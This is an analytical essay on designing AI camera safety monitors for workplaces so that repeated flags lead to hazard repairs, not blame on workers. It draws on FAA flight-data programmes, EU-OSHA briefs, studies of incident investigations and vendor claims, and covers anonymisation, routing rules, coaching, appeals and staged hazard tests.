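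The software hides the crew's identity when it first processes the data. A team of pilots and airline staff then checks whether the event was real, since an aircraft can seem off course when its crew is only switching to a parallel runway. The team also compares groups of flights, which the FAA says have proved more useful than single flights for finding the root causes of systemic problems. Fast descents by every type of aircraft at one airport suggest a problem with that airport, while fast descents by only one type suggest a problem with the aircraft or its procedures.

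Only a *gatekeeper*, normally a pilot from the pilots' union, can find out who was flying, and only for a limited time. The team might only count the flights that bank past 45 degrees, but ask the gatekeeper to contact a crew that banked past 60. The remedy can be new training, a revised procedure or redesigned equipment. If the airline doesn't act on a dangerous trend, the FAA can withdraw its approval, and the airline then loses its protection from fines based on the data.

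The FAA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) counts 57 carriers with existing programmes and 12 with new ones. It estimates 30 hours of paperwork a year for an existing programme and 100 for a new one, excluding the recorders, the analysts and the pilots' time. The FAA said in 2004 that such programmes could have "significant potential" to reduce accidents, and repeated this almost word for word in 2026, but it was stating an expectation rather than a measured effect. Airlines also differ from warehouses because pilots are hard to replace and often have a union that can negotiate the programme's terms.

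### A record of the place and the task

A typical flag includes a time, a clip and often a worker's name. A better record would describe the situation and leave out the name by default.

| Field | Where the entry comes from | What it helps to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Place, task and time | Camera and work schedule | Whether flags cluster in one spot |
| Expected and actual pace | Warehouse or production software | Whether people were rushing |
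| Staff planned and present | Rota | Whether anyone could have helped |
| Equipment within reach and its condition | Equipment list and repair log | Whether the safe method was possible |
| Earlier flags and hazard reports | The monitor and the reporting system | How long the employer has had notice |
| Temporary code for the person | The monitor | Whether several people did the same thing |

Most employers already hold this information, but in separate systems, so the main cost is connecting them. *Principles for implementation and use*, a brief commissioned by the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA, describes a German maker of gas detectors that has been working with its customers to put detector readings on the same platform as a site's other safety information. Missing entries should be marked "unknown", because a reader may take a blank under "equipment" to mean that nothing was wrong.

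The extra fields also prompt questions that investigators skip. Behm and Powell (2014), in *SH&E Problem Solving*, describe an employee who slipped from a ladder used to reach an electrical panel. The investigation listed climbing down incorrectly as the only cause and ladder training as the only remedy, and nobody asked why the panel was so high.

Keeping workers anonymous takes more than blurring faces. In *3 Common Myths About Computer Vision in Workplace Safety*, Vai Viswanathan (2025) of Voxel, which sells camera monitoring, points out that one unblurred frame is enough to identify someone, so an average over all frames is the wrong measure. He instead follows each person through the video and counts them as anonymous only if the software blurred a large enough share of their frames.

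Suppose a clip has 100 frames and the software has a 99% chance of blurring the person in each frame, independently of the others. The chance that it blurs all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so nearly two-thirds of such clips would contain at least one clear frame. The real share would probably be lower because misses tend to cluster. Viswanathan reasons that a person is anonymous only if the software blurs every frame, but his formula lets the user set a lower threshold.

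Even perfect blurring doesn't hide a worker's identity if only one picker was in aisle 14 at 10:42, since the rota identifies that person. The employer could give managers weekly totals instead of exact times and withhold clips from any place where fewer than, say, five people worked. These limits make the record less useful on a small night shift.

Some monitors need to identify people, such as those a mine uses to find its workers after an accident. EU-OSHA's *Towards transparency* describes a Swedish mining company that keeps location data on a drive that the workers' union owns and only the union can open. Rescue teams get the data in an emergency. Other employers could use the same arrangement for the list that links temporary codes to names.

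### What to watch besides helmets

When a monitor checks a worker's conduct, it should also check the conditions that could explain that conduct. On a roof, it should check for an open edge and a usable anchor as well as a harness. On a production line, it should log the line's speed along with any missing guard. Reinhold and colleagues warn that software that pushes people to work faster may lead them to remove machine guards to save time.

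Some of the most useful checks don't need a camera. A monitor can search the maintenance log for repair requests that nobody has answered for two weeks. A warehouse could also flag any station where the average picker exceeds a set number of repetitions per shift, such as the 1,940 that Amazon's researchers proposed.

Sometimes a machine can respond to the finding directly. In EU-OSHA's examples, a Swedish product that detects people near a forklift can connect to the truck's software and slow it down, and an American one can turn on the ventilation when the air becomes hazardous. Both responses are engineering controls, but the footpath still crosses the forklift's lane after the truck slows down, so the employer should still count these events and look for places where they recur.

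A longer watch list also produces more alerts. VentureBeat reports that David Stickler, chief executive of Big River Steel, told Fastmarkets he was concerned that a monitor might set off too many unnecessary alerts and even make the plant less safe. In the same VentureBeat article, the computer scientist Os Keyes expected managers to ignore a constant stream of notifications. An employer could avoid this by sounding an alarm only when someone could get hurt within minutes and putting everything else in a weekly count, but supervisors would then learn of some hazards days later.

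### Who receives a repeated flag

Finding a hazard isn't enough if the finding goes to someone who can't remove it. Behm and Powell read 249 investigation reports from seven organisations. The reports named a latent failure, such as poor design or understaffing, in 68% of cases and an unsafe act in 35%. Yet 88% recommended an administrative measure, such as training or a new procedure, and only 16% recommended elimination, substitution or an engineering control. Reports that named a latent failure did recommend engineering controls more often, so a better diagnosis helped somewhat.

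Behm and Powell suggest that safety staff recommend what they have the power to change. They can arrange training themselves, but moving an electrical panel requires an engineer and a budget. The sample is small and wasn't random. Four organisations sent in their reports, and the researchers found reports from three others online. But the explanation fits a supervisor who is alerted to a missing harness and has no money for a guardrail.

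Under one possible routing rule, the monitor warns the worker as soon as it detects an unsafe act and adds one to the count for that place and task. If three different people set off the same flag there within two weeks, the finding goes to the manager who controls the hazard, with the full record. That manager has a fixed time to choose a remedy and must give a written reason for choosing training over a physical change. After the deadline, the finding goes to the next manager up and to the safety committee. An open edge or a missing guard goes to the responsible manager at the first flag, because one detection is enough to show the hazard exists.

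The threshold of three flags in two weeks is arbitrary. It should be higher where hundreds of people pass, or chance alone will trigger it, and control limits from quality engineering can help set it. A cleaner who works alone at night can never reach it, because the flags must come from three different people. Any flagged worker should therefore be able to escalate the finding by adding a cause, such as "the stool is broken".

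The employer has to keep a list of who controls each hazard. This is fairly easy in a warehouse but harder on a building site, where the main contractor, the roofing firm and the scaffolder may each say that a roof edge is someone else's responsibility. The main contractor could be responsible by default until another firm accepts the hazard in writing. The employer must also give the managers on the list a budget to fix hazards, otherwise the rule only moves the blame from workers to managers.

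### A worker reaches overhead without a step stool

In this invented case, a picker in aisle 14 stretches on tiptoe for a box on the top shelf. Both monitors detect the movement.

| Stage | Ordinary monitor | Proposed design |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Worker's number, time, clip, "no step stool" | Aisle 14, top shelf; 300 items an hour expected; the only stool is broken, with a repair request open for 19 days; 11 flags from 7 people in two weeks |
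| Immediate response | Alert to the supervisor | Buzz on the picker's wristband |
| Who receives the finding | The supervisor | The manager who approves repairs and decides where stock goes |
| Likely remedy | Ten minutes of coaching, or a written warning | Repair the stool, move fast-selling goods to a lower shelf, or bolt a step to the rack |
| When the employer closes the case | When the picker signs the form | When flags in aisle 14 fall and stay down |

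A good supervisor with an ordinary monitor might walk to aisle 14 and notice that there is no stool. But the flag gives no reason to go there, and a supervisor with a long list of alerts may not have time.

Repairing the stool may not end the flags, because the pace gives people a reason to skip it. In the earlier example, using a stool for one item in 20 cut a picker's rate from 300 items an hour to 277. If a fixed step at the shelf added three seconds instead of 20, the average would be 12.15 seconds an item, or 296 items an hour. The picker would gain little by stretching, and the company would lose four items an hour instead of 23. If the manager prefers the portable stool, the expected rate for that aisle should drop to 277.

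The same design can also trace a problem to the worker. Suppose one picker out of forty keeps stretching to reach a shelf that has a working stool beside it. No other picker sets off the flag, so the finding goes to a coach, who might learn that the picker has a sore knee and avoids climbing, or has a bad habit. In this case, the ordinary monitor would have led to coaching sooner and with less effort.

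### Coaching kept apart from discipline

Coaching has the best evidence of any part of monitoring, but it requires knowing which workers to coach. Keeping records without names might therefore prevent it.

A wearable device made in Britain goes part of the way toward sending findings to whoever can fix the problem. According to EU-OSHA, it beeps or buzzes when a movement could strain the worker, who can then see personal results and short lessons in an app. Safety staff receive the same information only in anonymous, grouped form, which they can use to compare teams and sites. But in the NIOSH trial, warning lights without a coach had no clear effect on risky driving, and the device's buzzes and lessons may be more like those lights than like coaching.

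The airline gatekeeper is a better model. In a warehouse, the gatekeeper could be an experienced colleague whom the workers choose, who can see names and clips but has no power to discipline anyone. Supervisors would see only the grouped results. The role would take up the colleague's time, and large sites would need several gatekeepers.

It isn't known whether such coaching would work as well. If the drivers in the NIOSH trial improved because they feared for their jobs, a coach with no power over those jobs might achieve less. A fleet could test this by randomly assigning supervisors to coach at some depots and colleagues at others, then comparing the share of clips that show risky driving. Without such a test, the objection is only partly answered.

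Workers should receive their clip before any conversation about it, and the employer should keep it for as long as a warning based on it stays on file, so that the penalty can't outlast the evidence. Storing more video costs money and makes a leak more harmful, so the employer should delete clips that lead to no action.

Appeals should go to people who gain nothing from the result, such as a panel of one manager from another department and one worker. The employer should publish how many appeals succeed and why. If drivers win most appeals about one stop sign, the threshold or the camera is probably at fault, and the employer should have it corrected for all drivers.

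Workers can also improve the rules before the monitor flags anything. At an airline, pilots on the monitoring team help decide which events are real. In *Involving workers to boost their safety and health impact*, EU-OSHA recommends consulting workers from the start of the design, running a trial period and appointing worker ambassadors. But only 38% of European workplaces that used machines or software to monitor performance had discussed the effects on health and safety with their staff, according to Reinhold and colleagues.

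That discussion is best held early. Cebulla, Szpak and colleagues (2022), in *Applying ethics to AI in the workplace*, note that a system's harmful side effects are hardest to see when it is new, which is also when it is easiest to change. They propose a scorecard that lists risks to workers at each stage of adopting AI. A trial period in which flags carry no consequences would also help, because workers could safely report wrong flags. Airlines do something similar, usually collecting data for three to six months before a programme officially starts.

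### Counting repairs and staging hazards

An employer can sort closed cases by type of remedy to see whether flags lead to repairs. Hospitals have a scale for this from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Strong remedies, such as engineering controls, depend little on people changing what they do. Medium ones change policies or practices, and weak ones rely on training or reminders.

Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025), in *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, applied the scale to 300 investigations of serious incidents in Australian health services. They rated 43% of the recommendations weak and 51% medium, which leaves about 6% strong. An earlier review, *Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation in Local Health Care Incident Investigations*, found that fewer than 7% might count as strong. An employer that starts with a low share of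 strong remedies is therefore not unusual, at least compared with hospitals.

These studies counted recommended remedies, but an employer should count completed ones. Extra coaching lowers the share of strong remedies even when repairs continue as before, so the employer should also publish the number of repairs and how long hazards remained unfixed. Managers under pressure to raise their figures may classify a painted line as an engineering control, so someone outside the department could check whether each remedy would still protect a worker who had forgotten all their training.

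Pressure to act quickly can lead to worse repairs. Occupational Health & Safety suggests assigning and finishing at least one action from the monitor's data each day, to keep up momentum. That works for a spill or a blocked exit, but a guardrail may take a week, so managers with a daily target may put up a sign instead. A separate list for slow repairs would make this less likely.

An employer can stage hazards that nobody on the floor caused to test whether the monitor's reports blame workers for them, which counting repairs doesn't show. A tester could leave a pallet across a walkway before the shift starts, take a stool out of an aisle, or set up a harmless water leak beside a dummy cable. The tester then checks whether the monitor records the hazard, whether the report names a worker, who receives it and how long the repair takes. The staged hazards should look ordinary, since software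 can learn to spot planted errors by the traces they leave.

A few tests can't show that a monitor rarely blames workers wrongly. If it blames nobody in 20 staged hazards, its true rate of false blame could still be as high as 14%, because a monitor with that rate would pass all 20 tests about 5% of the time (0.86^20). After 60 clean tests, the upper limit on the false-blame rate, calculated the same way, falls to about 5%. Staging 60 hazards takes time, and each one needs a safety check so that the test doesn't injure anyone. A company that makes monitors could run most of these tests once for all its customers, leaving each site fewer to run itself.

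### What vendors offer and what agencies recommend

Vendors have made more progress on hiding faces than on making sure that managers fix what the cameras find.

| Design choice | Vendors' offers | Official guidance and research |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Voxel blurs bodies and Intenseye faces; Everguard described scoring workers for long-term coaching | EU-OSHA suggests codes instead of names, blurring and restricted access |
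| Grouping | Voxel reports by shift and zone; Intenseye scores whole sites | The FAA groups flights by airport and aircraft type |
| Type of remedy | Voxel's examples include training for a shift and environmental controls for a loading dock | EU-OSHA and the International Labour Organization refer to the hierarchy of controls |
| Duty to act | Voxel leaves it to the customer's staff | The FAA can withdraw protection from an airline that doesn't act |

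VentureBeat compared two vendors, Intenseye and Everguard, when California's warehouse quota law was still a proposal. Intenseye said it never identified people. Everguard's chief executive, however, mentioned individual safety scores and said customers generally wanted to keep data for a month or more, for insurance claims and accident reconstruction. Their products may have changed since.

Grouped data can still lead to weak remedies. In one of Viswanathan's sample findings, the third shift has 40% more ergonomic risk, and the suggested response is "consider additional training". But the third shift may have fewer people, heavier goods or a broken lift table. Blurring everyone's face would protect individuals from blame, but not the shift as a group.

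He also describes an unnamed unionised factory in the American Midwest, where the union opposed the cameras until it had studied the technical specifications. He reports "significant reductions" in near misses within six months but gives no figures. The cameras found spills and blocked emergency exits, which supports a broad watch list. His account is weaker evidence that the cameras prevented injuries.

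EU-OSHA reports workers' concern that responsibility for safety will pass from the employer to them. It warns that employers who rely on these systems may skip risk assessments or fail to correct hazards. The International Labour Organization, the UN agency for work, recommends in Safety+Health's *New tech must be carefully managed to keep workers safe* that the hierarchy of controls guide prevention and that technology not replace other protections. *Principles for implementation and use* and *Towards transparency* give employers good principles but don't specify who must receive a repeated flag or how soon that person must act, so employers could follow both briefs and still answer every flag with training.

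### Reckless acts

Some people take serious risks for no good reason, and a monitor that never named anyone would protect them too. Aviation deals with this through an exception for criminal or deliberate acts. Otherwise, a U.S. Department of Transportation rule bars the FAA from using data from an approved programme to penalise an airline or its employees.

An exception for "deliberate" acts would be too broad for a warehouse, because a picker who skips the stool to keep up also does so on purpose. A workable exception would cover someone who knew the danger, had a safe way to do the job and still put themselves or others at risk of serious injury. A driver who races a forklift at colleagues meets that test, but the pickers in aisle 14 don't, because their only stool was broken. The gatekeeper and a manager from another department could decide together whether to release a name, and record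 why. They will sometimes get it wrong, but the appeal panel can correct them. This seems an adequate reply, provided the employer also counts how often it uses the exception.

### Why an employer might not want the fuller record

An employer may prefer a tool that records workers' mistakes to one that records its own. In the United States, the law on employee misconduct strengthens that preference because a record of warnings to workers can help a company avoid a fine. The same monitoring data can also save money, which can partly offset this preference. A manager who learns that pickers lose 20 seconds at every high shelf has a reason to move the stock, even if shoulder injuries don't concern them. Occupational Health & Safety recommends involving operations managers in these projects partly because they may use the same data to find more efficient ways to work.

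That argument fails when the safer method is slower. Airlines accept records of their own problems partly because the FAA offers them protection from enforcement in return. A workplace regulator could offer a similar bargain, such as waiving fines for hazards that an employer's monitor finds and the employer fixes by a deadline. Without such a bargain or a legal duty, employers have little reason to choose the fuller record, however the monitor is designed.

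The record can also help an injured worker's lawyer. If the picker in aisle 14 tears a shoulder, the entry about a stool that stayed broken for 19 days would be valuable evidence. Employers can partly reduce this risk by making repairs quickly, because a record of a hazard repaired two days later helps the defence. Not keeping a record is also risky, since regulators can hold a company liable for hazards it should have known about.

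A company that expects to leave hazards unfixed has more to fear from the record, and no answer would satisfy both it and its workers. If the law kept the whole record secret, the picker couldn't prove that the stool had been broken, but if it protects nothing, managers may write vague entries and coaches may stop taking notes. One compromise is to protect the coaching notes but give workers access to the log of hazards and repairs. Managers could still record too little in that log, so the staged tests should also check whether each planted hazard appears in it with the right date.
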